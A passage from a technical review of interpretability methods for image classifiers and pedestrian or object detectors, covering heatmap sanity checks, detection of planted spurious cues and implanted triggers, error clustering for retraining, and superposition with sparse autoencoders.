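To find channels that represent the surroundings, the researchers computed a context score, which is the share of a channel's positive relevance that falls outside the object's box, and averaged it over many images. If 6 units of relevance fall inside the box and 2 outside, the score is 0.25. Among the channels relevant to "person" in YOLOv6, they found some for kites, horses, beaches and the spray around surfboards. Activation would have worked poorly in place of relevance. A channel for giraffe skin was active on every giraffe in a picture,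 so for a box around one giraffe, activation on the others would have counted as background.

They checked the context scores by covering the background with noise, grey or random colours, at full or half strength, and measuring how much each channel's relevance changed. The correlation between this change and the context score was 0.80 in one detector and 0.71 in the other. That is good agreement, but both quantities come from LRP, so the check can't reveal an error that affects both. It also measures changes inside the network rather than changes in detections, and a noisy background is unusual for the detector.

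The dog and frisbee example is more direct. The researchers noticed that frisbee detections relied on channels for dogs. When they removed the dog from a photograph by in-painting, YOLOv6 no longer found the frisbee. They separately switched off the dog channels, which lowered the raw frisbee score by about 6% in images with a dog. It had no significant effect in images without one, so the ablation didn't simply damage frisbee detection in general. Still, a 6% loss would change the outcome only for borderline detections, and the photograph is a single example.

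The detector relied more on person channels to detect surfboards than on surfboard channels to detect people. This may be because 97% of surfboards in the training data appear with a person, but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard. In some images, switching off just three background channels made the detector miss the surfboard.

The method would also work for legs if an analyst ranked the channels by how much of their relevance for "person" falls on the legs.

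### Scoring hidden features with a Bayesian network

In *Quantifying the Importance of Latent Features in Neural Networks* (2022), Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues build a simplified statistical model of the network and measure how sensitive this model is to changes in each feature. Their method uses neither gradients nor heatmaps.

They choose a few layers and condense each layer's activations into two or three features, for example with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of activations that vary most. They divide the range of each feature into intervals and count how often the intervals occur together in the training data. The result is a Bayesian network, a set of linked tables that contain the probability of each feature's interval given the intervals in the previous layer.

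The method scores a feature by moving it to a neighbouring interval in every sample and computing how much the samples' probabilities change. Suppose features A and B can each be low or high. A is high with probability 0.3, and B, which is in the next layer, is high in 80% of cases when A is high. A sample with both features high has a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Moving B to low changes this to 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The larger these changes are across the data, the higher the feature's importance score.

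This score measures how unusual a combination of features becomes, not how much it influences the output. A feature could be closely related to the others and have no effect on the output. Alshareef and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't yet relate the features to the network's decisions.

The final weights also hardly differ between features. In an example with six features, the highest weight is 0.192 and the lowest, calculated from the reported distances, is about 0.141. Equal weights would each be 0.167. The formula causes much of this, because it takes exponentials of small numbers and then scales them to add up to 1.

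The experiments tested two small classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10's ten classes. The probabilities shifted for most kinds of adversarial images, so the method may be more useful for recognising unfamiliar internal states. In a pedestrian detector, such a state might be an active torso feature without the usual leg feature. But each feature mixes many maps, so a high score wouldn't identify a particular channel.

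### Heatmaps from networks with random weights

A simple edge detector needs no training to highlight a pedestrian's legs, so a heatmap that highlights them can look convincing without reflecting what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore tested whether heatmaps depend on this learning. They replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and recomputed the heatmaps at each stage. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels and compared their heatmaps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

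Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their heatmaps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their heatmaps stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients during the backward pass, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by the Grad-CAM heatmap.

When the researchers randomised many layers, the integrated gradients heatmap for an image of a bird still showed the bird's outline. However, the signs of the values were scrambled, so the correlation with the original heatmap fell to about zero when signs were taken into account. The outline remains because the method multiplies the gradient by the image, which still contains the bird.

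Adebayo and colleagues use a network with one convolutional layer to explain the resemblance to edge detection. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nearby rectified values are above zero. This pattern is constant across an even surface but changes at an edge, so edges stand out whatever the weights are.

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied the tests to three detectors trained on COCO. They scored how much the heatmaps changed in 15 detections, using visual criteria such as texture and artefacts:

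| | EfficientDet-D0 | SSD | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 7 | 5 | 5 |

They conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the heatmap method. One reason is that EfficientDet has no rectification, so Guided Backpropagation has nothing to discard and becomes the plain gradient. In Faster R-CNN, the random weights produced a checkerboard pattern in the heatmaps, which lowered the scores. The criteria leave a lot of room for judgement, and in one place they describe Faster R-CNN as failing, while in another they describe all the methods as passing. Still, an engineer can't assume that a method that passed on a classifier will pass on a particular detector.

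### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images can determine the result of these checks. If a picture contains a single digit on a black background, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit. Two similar heatmaps are then weak evidence about the method that produced them.

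Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct heatmap is known. One used pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both objects in an untrained network but only the espresso in the trained one, so it passed the test of whether heatmaps change with training. This shows that its heatmaps can depend on training, but not that they are reliable for ordinary photographs, where Adebayo and colleagues found almost no change. Yona and Greenfeld agree that a useful heatmap has to depend on the network, but they consider the test too weak to choose between methods.

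*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raises two further problems. One is that the test favours noisy heatmaps, because it counts low similarity between the heatmaps before and after randomisation as a success, and two heatmaps of pure noise have very low similarity. Plain gradients are noisy, which may help them pass.

The other concerns networks that are only partly randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of smooth water, no set of weights in the upper layers can make the output depend on it, so an accurate heatmap should leave the water blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Binder and colleagues saw this in VGG-16, where lake surfaces and grass remained unimportant after they had randomised the upper layers. In ResNet-34, where some connections bypass individual layers, randomising one layer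 left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so an accurate heatmap should have stayed similar too.

They also found that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP predicted the effect of covering parts of an image clearly better than plain gradients did, even though they had done worse in the randomisation test. The covering test is also flawed, because the researchers filled the covered areas with blurred copies, which retain some information. But the disagreement between the two tests is a good reason not to rank methods by the randomisation test alone.

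These objections don't apply to a heatmap that stays the same when every layer is random, because no learned lower layers remain to explain the similarity and noise would have made the heatmaps differ.

Researchers still used the test in 2025 and 2026, mostly as a minimum requirement alongside other tests. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it and describes a newer version that averages over noisy copies of the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) has a checklist that calls for at least one randomisation test, a measure of accuracy and a measure of stability. The paper also says that a method largely insensitive to the weights shouldn't by itself support strong claims about a model's reasoning.

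Papers differ in how they run and interpret the randomisation test. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) randomises all the weights, which avoids the objection about intact lower layers, and reports a correlation of 0.278 between the heatmaps before and after. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites Binder and colleagues and treats the test as complementary. The heatmaps from one of its own methods hardly change when the last three layers of VGG16 are randomised, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. Because the convolutional layers were intact, this could reflect either the method's insensitivity to the weights or the effect that Binder and colleagues describe. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers and takes a larger change as a sign of greater dependence on the weights. Noise would again score well on this measure.

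### Reading a missed fire truck off a heatmap

Even a heatmap that passes these tests may not show why a detector missed an object. In *FireRescue*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a data set of 15,980 images of fire and rescue scenes, mostly for use with drones, and modified the detector YOLOv12 to find fire trucks, firefighters, flames and smoke. In the smallest version, their changes raised the share of objects found from 62.6% to 65.7%. They used Grad-CAM to compare the original and modified detectors on three difficult scenes.

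The original detector's heatmaps had almost no heat over the fire trucks it missed and some over the background. The researchers write that these heatmaps "clearly reveal the reason for its missed detections", namely that the model attended to the wrong areas. The new detector's heatmaps were bright over the trucks, including the folding arm of a partly hidden one.

But a detector that misses a truck will usually have a low truck score there, and weak maps at that position contribute to the low score. The heatmap is therefore mostly another description of the miss. It doesn't show whether smoke weakened the maps, whether the truck was too small for the grid, or whether later layers gave too little weight to features that were present. Xu and colleagues also don't say which score or layer they used. If they started from the score of another box, the area around the missed truck could be dark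 because that box didn't depend on it.

Their interpretation of a false detection is even weaker. They take a mixture of red and green over an ordinary vehicle as evidence that channels for different classes were active there. But they describe deeper red as stronger attention, and Grad-CAM adds all the channels into one value per position, so the colours can't show which class a channel supports.

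In the pedestrian example, the heatmap does not show that the weakened leg map caused the miss. The detector computes score = 0.9 × legs + 0.1 × torso, and covering the legs lowers the score to 0.85, which is too low for a detection. The leg map then contributes 0.45 and the torso map 0.40, so the heatmap is dark and gives both maps about equal importance. Restoring the leg map raises the score to 4.9 and brings the detection back, whereas doubling the torso map raises it only to 1.25. For the fire truck, the researchers could have taken the map values from a frame with the same truck in the same place but no smoke, inserted them into the smoky frame a few channels at a time, and recorded which ones made the detector find the truck.

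## Experiments with weaknesses that are known or then repaired

Nobody could check the explanation for the missed fire truck, because nobody knew why the detector had missed it. Researchers can avoid this problem in two ways. They can train a network to have a weakness they have chosen and see whether a diagnostic method finds it. They can also act on the diagnosis of an ordinary network, usually by retraining it on more images of the kind it gets wrong, and count the errors again. Either experiment can show that a diagnosis is wrong, which researchers can't learn from how plausible a heatmap looks.

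### Planting a false cue

A false cue is a feature that predicts a class in the training images but has no real connection with it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted such cues in X-rays of hands (five stages of development), X-rays of knees (five grades of arthritis) and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class ("pre-puberty" in the hand X-rays). They used a six-layer network and ResNet-50, and trained five networks for each condition.

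They then confirmed that the networks had learned the cue. They took images without the cue that a network assigned to another class, added the cue, and scored the network by the fraction that switched to the cue's class. For example, if 180 of 200 X-rays switch to "pre-puberty" when the tag is added, the score is 0.9. They treated a network as dependent on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. Because the score uses only the network's output, they knew which networks depended on the cue before looking at any heatmaps.

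The researchers tested four heatmap methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from noisy copies of the image. To compare heatmaps, they used a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. They regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are some of the results for the tag:

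| Heatmaps compared | Hands, plain gradient | Hands, Guided Backpropagation | Dogs, plain gradient | Dogs, Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent network, tag in image, against an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Normal network, tag in image, against the same ideal heatmap | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Dependent against normal network, no tag in image | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

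The heatmaps in the first row correctly highlighted a visible cue that the network used, but those in the second row also highlighted the tag in networks that ignored it. For the dogs, the plain gradient came closer to the ideal heatmap in the normal network (0.76) than in the dependent one (0.71). A tag with lettering has many sharp edges, and gradients tend to outline edges whatever the network has learned. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the network relies on it. Adding the tag to other images and checking whether the predicted class changes is a much better test.

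The third row simulates an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues argue that the heatmaps would not alert the engineer in this case. That fits Guided Backpropagation, whose heatmaps from the two networks looked much alike for the hands. It fits the plain gradient less well, because a similarity of 0.37 is weak on their scale. But this difference may not alert the engineer either, since two normal networks trained from different random starting weights probably also produce different heatmaps. Comparing two normal networks would have shown how much of the difference came from the cue.

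The blurred background was harder to find even when it was in the image. For the hands, the similarity to the ideal heatmap was only 0.13 to 0.21. But a table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison, so this result is less certain.

### Users with and without a suspicion

The same study asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge networks that classify dog breeds. They rated how likely they were to recommend each network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group explicitly about possible false cues and didn't tell the other. The table shows the median ratings:

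| What participants saw | Normal network, not told | Dependent network, not told | Normal network, told | Dependent network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who saw concept scores and had been warned about possible cues gave the dependent network a median rating below the midpoint of 3. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the user has no prior suspicion. The medians are slightly more favourable, because heatmaps and concept scores lowered the dependent network's rating from 4 to 3 even among people who hadn't been warned, but a neutral rating is unlikely to stop anyone from using a faulty network. For people who saw heatmaps, the warning did not change the medians.

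Concept scores come from TCAV, a method that works on a network's internal activations. The user collects images that contain a concept, such as the tag, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations from those of other images. The classifier's weights form a direction, which is a weighted mixture of feature maps. The gradient shows whether the class score rises when the activations move in that direction. If the direction is 0.8 for map A and 0.6 for map B, and the gradients are 2 and −1, the score changes at a rate of 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.0, so the concept has a positive influence on the class.

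The TCAV scores revealed the networks' reliance on the tag or the stripes when the researchers tested that cue as a concept. But when they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, the scores didn't differ detectably between dependent and normal networks. The scores didn't reveal reliance on the blur even when the researchers tested for it directly. TCAV can therefore confirm reliance on a visible cue, but only if someone already suspects that cue.

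*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown false cues. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. But even if explanations differ measurably between networks with and without a false cue, an engineer usually has only one network and must recognise the problem by inspecting it.

Like the participants who knew what to look for, Burton and colleagues had a specific weakness in mind in the 2019 pedestrian study. They were already concerned about hidden lower bodies when they searched for maps that were active there. Their success is not evidence that the same procedure would have revealed a weakness they hadn't thought of.

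### Recovering implanted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, made the search harder. They implanted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, each of which made it give a particular wrong answer. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into the image, four were changes to the style of the whole image, and four were everyday objects that occur naturally in photographs. On validation images, the pasted pictures worked 92% to 98% of the time, the styles 82% to 100%, and the natural objects 31% to 43%. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

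The researchers first tested 16 heatmap tools on this kind of network and on a VGG-19. They gave the tools images with a visible trigger pasted in and measured how well each heatmap matched the area the trigger covered. Most of the tools did little or no better than a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network. An engineer who didn't know about the trigger would do even worse, because the available images might not contain it.

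Feature synthesis doesn't need such images. It starts from a chosen output and optimises an image, or part of one, until the network gives that output. If the result looks like the trigger, a person can recognise it. Casper and colleagues tried seven existing methods, produced 100 images with each and kept the ten with the best scores. They judged the methods by how much these images helped people to find the triggers. The synthesis methods did better than the heatmap tools despite having less information, but the researchers still saw much room for improvement. The best method on average over the 12 triggers used an image generator to create the altered patch.

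Some of the methods directly use the network's internal features. For these, the researchers doubled each activation in the layer before the output, one at a time, and picked the ten that raised the wrong class's score the most. They then synthesised images that strongly activate those ten. This procedure measures the features' influence before examining what they respond to, whereas the 2019 pedestrian study examined only responses.

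The synthesis methods were told which wrong class the trigger produces and, where a trigger worked only on images of one class, that class too. Without knowing the wrong class, an engineer would have to repeat the search for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. This matters less for a pedestrian detector, because the engineer already knows to look for missed people.

Synthetic images are also often hard to describe, and even when one looks like a familiar object, the network may be responding to some other pattern in it. Casper and colleagues therefore developed SNAFUE, a method that searches for natural images that cause errors when pasted into another image. In pedestrian detection, it could look for everyday obstacles that make a detector miss the person behind them. An engineer could name the obstacle and photograph it in a real street, which would be a fairer test than a synthetic pattern.

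The results for implanted triggers may still overstate how well tools find ordinary weaknesses. Casper and colleagues point out that networks tend to learn such triggers particularly strongly, and they don't regard their benchmark as a sufficient measure of a tool's value. The natural objects are probably the most realistic of the three types, and they had the lowest success rates.

### How to plant a reliance on legs

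None of these experiments planted a weakness like the one in the pedestrian study. A false cue or trigger causes an error when it is present and usually has nothing to do with the object, whereas legs are part of a person and the detector performs poorly when they are absent. A heatmap that is bright over a pedestrian's legs looks reasonable, so it gives a user less reason for suspicion than one that is bright over a hospital tag.

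Henriksson and colleagues' two half-body detectors could already serve as a test, because tests with a pasted wall showed that the detector trained on lower halves depends on legs far more than the one trained on upper halves. Someone could apply the 2019 procedure to both and count the maps that lose their activation when a mask covers the legs. If the counts were similar, the procedure couldn't distinguish harmful reliance from harmless reliance.

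A better version would use detectors that all draw boxes around the whole body. Researchers would train one group on images in which people's upper bodies are often covered, and the other on images in which their legs are often covered. The first group should then learn to depend more on legs. After checking this with separate test images, the researchers would give the networks to analysts without saying which group each came from. The share of networks that the analysts sort correctly would directly measure how much their method reveals.

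### Grouping the errors of ordinary networks

In an ordinary network, nobody knows the weaknesses in advance, so someone has to judge which features are legitimate. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2022) labelled features from the layer before the output as core or spurious, then corrupted the corresponding image regions. Another approach is to start from the errors and look for groups with a common cause.

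*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) presents such a method, HUDD, developed with a supplier of car sensors. HUDD takes every test image that the network gets wrong and uses layer-wise relevance propagation to compute the relevance of each activation. It then groups images with similar relevance values. An engineer looks at a few images from each group and tries to work out what they have in common.

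Suppose a layer has only two activations, and their relevance values are (0.8, 0.1) for one failing image, (0.7, 0.1) for a second and (0.1, 0.9) for a third. The distance between the first two is 0.1, and the distance between the first and third is √(0.7² + 0.8²), or about 1.06, so HUDD would group the first two images. It groups the images this way for each layer and keeps the layer with the most compact groups.

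In a convolutional layer, the comparison covers every position of every feature map (256 maps with 169 positions each for one layer of AlexNet). Two images with the same problem in different places can therefore be far apart. This is a minor issue for the centred faces and eyes that Fahmy and colleagues mostly used, but pedestrians can appear anywhere in a street scene. For a detector, the analyst would have to align the maps with each person's box or average them over it.

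The researchers tested six networks, one each for recognising the direction of a driver's gaze, closed eyes, head position, points on the face, traffic signs and eyeglasses. They call the eyeglasses task object detection, but that network only decides whether a person wears glasses, and none of the six draws boxes around objects. HUDD sorted the errors of the face-point network into 71 groups and those of each other network into 14 to 20. An engineer who looks at five images per group would inspect between 1.5% and 23% of the errors.

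Some groups revealed problems that are not learned weaknesses. In one group from the gaze network, the eyes looked straight ahead, but none of the network's eight classes meant "centre". More training images can't solve this unless engineers also add the missing class. In two groups from the head-position network, the faces had visible white teeth, which never appeared in the training images. The researchers hadn't listed teeth as a possible cause, so this is a promising example of finding a weakness they didn't already suspect. They could have confirmed that teeth were the cause by simulating the same head with and without visible teeth.

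### Similar images and common causes

For four of the networks, simulators had generated the images, so Fahmy and colleagues could check the groups against exact values for gaze angle, lighting and other properties. They measured

reduction in variance = 1 − (variance within the group / variance over all failing images).

If the variance of the head angle is 400 over all errors and 100 within one group, the reduction is 0.75. At least one property had a reduction of 0.5 or more in 57% of groups for closed eyes, 96% for face points, and 100% for gaze and head position.

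This shows that the groups contain similar images, but similar images may not share a cause of failure. Suppose 30% of the failing images are dark and form one group. If 30% of the correctly classified images are also dark, darkness doesn't explain the errors. HUDD groups only failing images, so an engineer needs to compare each group with the images that the network classified correctly.

A second check was closer to a test against a known answer. The researchers listed values likely to cause errors, such as a gaze angle on the boundary between two classes. They counted a group as explained if at least one listed property had a reduction of 0.5 or more and an average close to a listed value. This was true of 87% of the gaze groups, 57% of the closed-eye groups and 88% of the head-position groups.

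"Close" is a generous standard here. The boundaries between gaze classes are 45° apart, and an average counted as close if it was within 11.25° of a boundary, on either side. Half of all possible angles meet this condition, so some groups could have passed by chance.

*Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction and Clustering* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) later measured what share of the listed values at least one group covered. HUDD's groups covered 71% for gaze, 50% for closed eyes and 60% for head position. These results weaken the original abstract's claim that HUDD had found all the distinct causes of error.

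The later paper introduces a successor, SAFE, which passes the failing images through a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and groups them by the features that this second network computes. It uses no information from inside the tested network. SAFE's groups covered a median of 92%, 64% and 80% of the same values. Extracting its features took at most 3.5 minutes, whereas computing HUDD's heatmaps took up to 65.

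Attaoui and colleagues also tested whether people can name what the images in a group have in common. Nineteen doctoral students chose from a list of descriptions, such as abnormally open eyes. They were right in 89% of cases with five images, 84% with ten and 74% with fifteen, though with so few participants the differences could be due to chance. Like the warned participants in the false-cue study, the students received the possible answers in advance, which made their task easier than having to think of a description such as "visible teeth" themselves.

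### What retraining gained

Both methods also select new training images. They compare a large pool of unlabelled images with the groups of errors, and engineers label the most similar ones. The network then trains on its original images plus the new ones. To test whether HUDD's selection helps, the researchers also labelled an equal number of random images from the pool. They retrained one version of the network with only the random images it had got wrong, and another with all of them. In each case, they duplicated images until the added sets were the same size.

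The table shows the accuracy on the test set, with the better of the two random versions from Fahmy and colleagues:

| Network | Before | Random images | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% | 96.74% |
| Closed eyes | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% | 96.29% |
| Head position | 44.07% | 66.73% | 68.13% | 69.58% |
| Face points | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% | 79.17% |
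| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% | 93.47% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% | 97.14% |

The HUDD paper's introduction reports improvements of up to 30.24 percentage points. That figure is for the face-point network, which improved by 28.84 points with random images. Across the six networks, HUDD's advantage over random selection was between 0.30 and 2.08 points. The advantage may be even smaller for eyeglasses, because the SAFE paper reports 97.04% for both HUDD and one of the random versions.

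SAFE had a larger advantage, from less than half a point for eyeglasses to 5.34 points for face points. But the amounts of added data were not always equal. For face points, SAFE selected 659 images and HUDD 502, so some of SAFE's largest gain may come from adding 31% more images.

The remaining advantage may come partly from reusing the test set. Both methods find groups of errors in the test set, select new images that resemble them, and then measure accuracy on the same test set. Random selection doesn't use the test set to choose images. The problem could be serious for head position and face points, where all the test images show a single computer-generated face and the pool contains two others. If one of those two looks more like the test face, the methods may select more images of it. A second test set with new faces would show how much of the gain carries over to them.

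The comparison with SAFE also counts against the idea that looking inside the network leads to better repairs. HUDD used the network's own internal relevance values, and SAFE did better with features from an unrelated network. But the two methods also form groups and select images differently, so this doesn't prove that internal values are useless. To measure what the internal values contribute, someone would have to run the same grouping and selection procedure on both kinds of features.

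For the eyeglasses network, the success of the repair depended little on the diagnosis. HUDD divided the network's errors into 14 groups and SAFE divided them into only two, yet accuracy after retraining differed by just 0.10 points between the two methods. At least one of these groupings must be too fine or too coarse.

### Counting the errors by cause

Overall accuracy is a weak check on a diagnosis because almost any additional data can improve it. A better check is to count the errors for each suspected cause separately. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 100 people whose legs are hidden and 100 people in poor light, and the engineers retrain it in two ways:

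| | Misses, legs hidden | Misses, poor light | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| After adding 500 images of people with hidden legs | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| After adding 500 random street images | 65 | 70 | 135 |

The totals are almost the same, but retraining with the hidden-leg images fixed 60 of the misses it was meant to fix, while retraining with random images fixed 35. If the selected images had done no better than random ones in the first column, the engineers would have little reason to blame a shortage of such images. They would also need to check that the retrained detector doesn't produce more false detections.

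A successful repair of this kind confirms that hidden legs were a problem and that more training data helps. It doesn't show which feature maps were responsible, because retraining can change every weight in the network. The detector might learn to rely more on heads and torsos and leave its leg maps as they were. Those maps would still lose their activation when a mask covers the legs, but the detector would no longer miss the person. Repeating the 2019 measurements on the repaired detector would test whether a large drop in the leg maps is a useful warning sign. If the percentages hardly changed while the misses disappeared, it would be a poor one.

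Repairing the maps directly is a more direct test. In *Occluded Pedestrian Detection Through Guided Attention in CNNs*, Zhang, Yang and Schiele (2018) found that some channels in a pedestrian detector correspond to particular body parts, and they reweighted these channels to detect partly hidden people. When the legs are hidden, for example, the detector can give more weight to the channels for the head and torso.

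To attribute an improvement to the body parts, researchers would need a control detector with the same additional layers and training images but no guidance about which parts are visible. They could also give the detector wrong guidance, for instance by increasing the weight of the leg channels when the legs are hidden. If the channels represent the body parts they are labelled with, the detector should miss more people with hidden legs than it does with the correct weights.

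## Theory: which hidden features can be said to matter

Changing the weight of a detector's "leg" or "head" channels only makes sense if those channels represent the body parts in their labels. Most of the experiments described so far make this assumption and three others: that a label drawn from example images holds for other images, that the network uses the feature at the chosen layer, and that the effects of single maps add up. An ablation gives a correct number even if all four assumptions are false, but the number may describe something other than the labeled feature.

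### More features than channels

A layer with 384 channels may have to represent far more than 384 features of street scenes. It can do so by storing each feature as a direction, a fixed pattern of values across several channels, and letting the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the directions as almost at right angles to each other, which limits the interference between them.

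Take a layer with two channels in which "legs" lies along (1, 1) and "bag" along (1, −1). Legs of strength *L* and a bag of strength *B* give these values, before rectification:

channel 1 = *L* + *B*, channel 2 = *L* − *B*.

Later layers can recover the legs as half the sum of the two channels and the bag as half their difference. For a person with *L* = 3 and *B* = 1, an analyst could intervene in three ways:

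| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Legs recovered | Bag recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Channel 1 set to zero | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Channel 2 set to zero | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Leg direction removed | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Switching off channel 1 damages both features, and switching off channel 2 weakens the leg feature and exaggerates the bag feature. The leg feature is spread across both channels, so to remove only the legs, the analyst has to subtract 3 × (1, 1) from the two channels together.

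Channel 1 responds to bags as well as legs, but it could still be mistaken for a leg map in the 2019 pedestrian study. Covering the legs of a person without a bag lowers its value from 3 to 0. A bag of strength 3 would bring the value back to 3, even with no legs in view.

With two features and two channels, the network could have given each feature its own channel. Superposition in the strict sense begins with a third feature, such as strollers along (1, 0). A stroller of strength 2 gives the values (2, 0), from which later layers would compute a leg strength of 1 even though no legs are present. A bias of −1 followed by rectification removes this false reading and reduces a genuine leg reading of 3 to 2. This works well as long as few of the features occur together.

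Trained vision networks contain polysemantic channels, which respond to unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) mainly studies small artificial networks, but it notes that InceptionV1, an image classifier that researchers have examined neuron by neuron, has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers. The paper presents superposition as likely in real networks, but it presents as much less certain whether the geometry of its small models occurs there too. A shortage of channels may not be the only cause of polysemanticity. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work in which polysemantic channels arose incidentally, from noise or from a training penalty that favours sparse activations.

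Shu, who ranked channels by their association with a cat's tail, also found that deep channels are far from specialised. In four classifiers, pictures reconstructed from single deep channels each retained the whole scene and differed mainly in texture, colour and emphasis. The channels that raise a class score together produced a picture containing both object and background, and so did the channels that lower it. Only when these two pictures were added did much of the shared content cancel out, leaving a picture concentrated on the object. Some of this may come from the method, since Shu trained its correction steps to make the pictures add up to the input image. But if the account is right, a deep channel's role depends on which other channels cancel parts of its content, and a label for that channel alone will be misleading.

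### Looking for directions

An analyst who suspects superposition can look for directions instead of channels. TCAV finds a direction by comparing images with and without a concept, so the result depends on the choice of images. In the two-channel layer, suppose the images with visible legs have *L* = 4 and an average *B* of 2, because many of the people carry bags. The comparison images have neither legs nor bags. The difference between the two averages is 4 × (1, 1) + 2 × (1, −1) = (6, 2), which mixes legs with bags. If the comparison images contained bags equally often, the difference would be (4, 4), the correct direction for legs.

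Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to approximate a layer's activations as

activations ≈ constant + sum over features *i* of (strength *i* × direction *i*),

with only a few strengths above zero at a time. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained such autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many features as channels. One neuron in the network responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features: one for each curve and one for both. With a stronger penalty on non-zero strengths, the feature for both curves shrank and the other two grew, so it was probably a by-product of the settings.

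The autoencoders also found curve detectors for orientations that no single neuron covers. A search through individual maps, as in the 2019 study, could therefore overlook a leg feature spread over several of them. However, Gorton presents these findings as examples, not as a systematic survey. The evidence consists of images and synthetic curves that activate the features, so it shows what the features respond to but not how much they influence the network's output.

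To measure a feature's influence, an analyst would subtract strength × direction at every position and run the later layers again. The analyst should keep the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, since discarding it would add the autoencoder's errors to the feature's measured effect. The analyst could instead change the network so that ordinary ablation works. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes a method by Hesse and colleagues that splits a mixed channel into several channels with one concept each by rewiring a trained convolutional network, without retraining it.

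### Do the same directions come back?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same network, changing only the autoencoders' random starting weights. For one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. If autoencoders found the features a network really uses, they should find the same ones each time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

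*Aligned Training* (2026) measures agreement between two autoencoders by matching each direction in one to the closest direction in the other, then averaging the cosine similarities of the pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. If the first autoencoder has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the second has (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), the best matches score 0.8 and 1, and the average is 0.9. The paper's modified training procedure improves this score significantly in a language model. According to the paper, archetypal autoencoders, a rival design, appear stable because the autoencoders in the comparison started from the same weights.

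Autoencoders can get a low score even when they capture the same information about the network. If information about leg position occupies a plane, one autoencoder may describe it with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each direction's best match scores only 0.71, although both pairs span the same plane. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) finds this pattern in an artificial model and argues that it explains many unstable features in real ones. It also reports that stable features carry most of the information relevant to prediction, while unstable ones have little effect individually.

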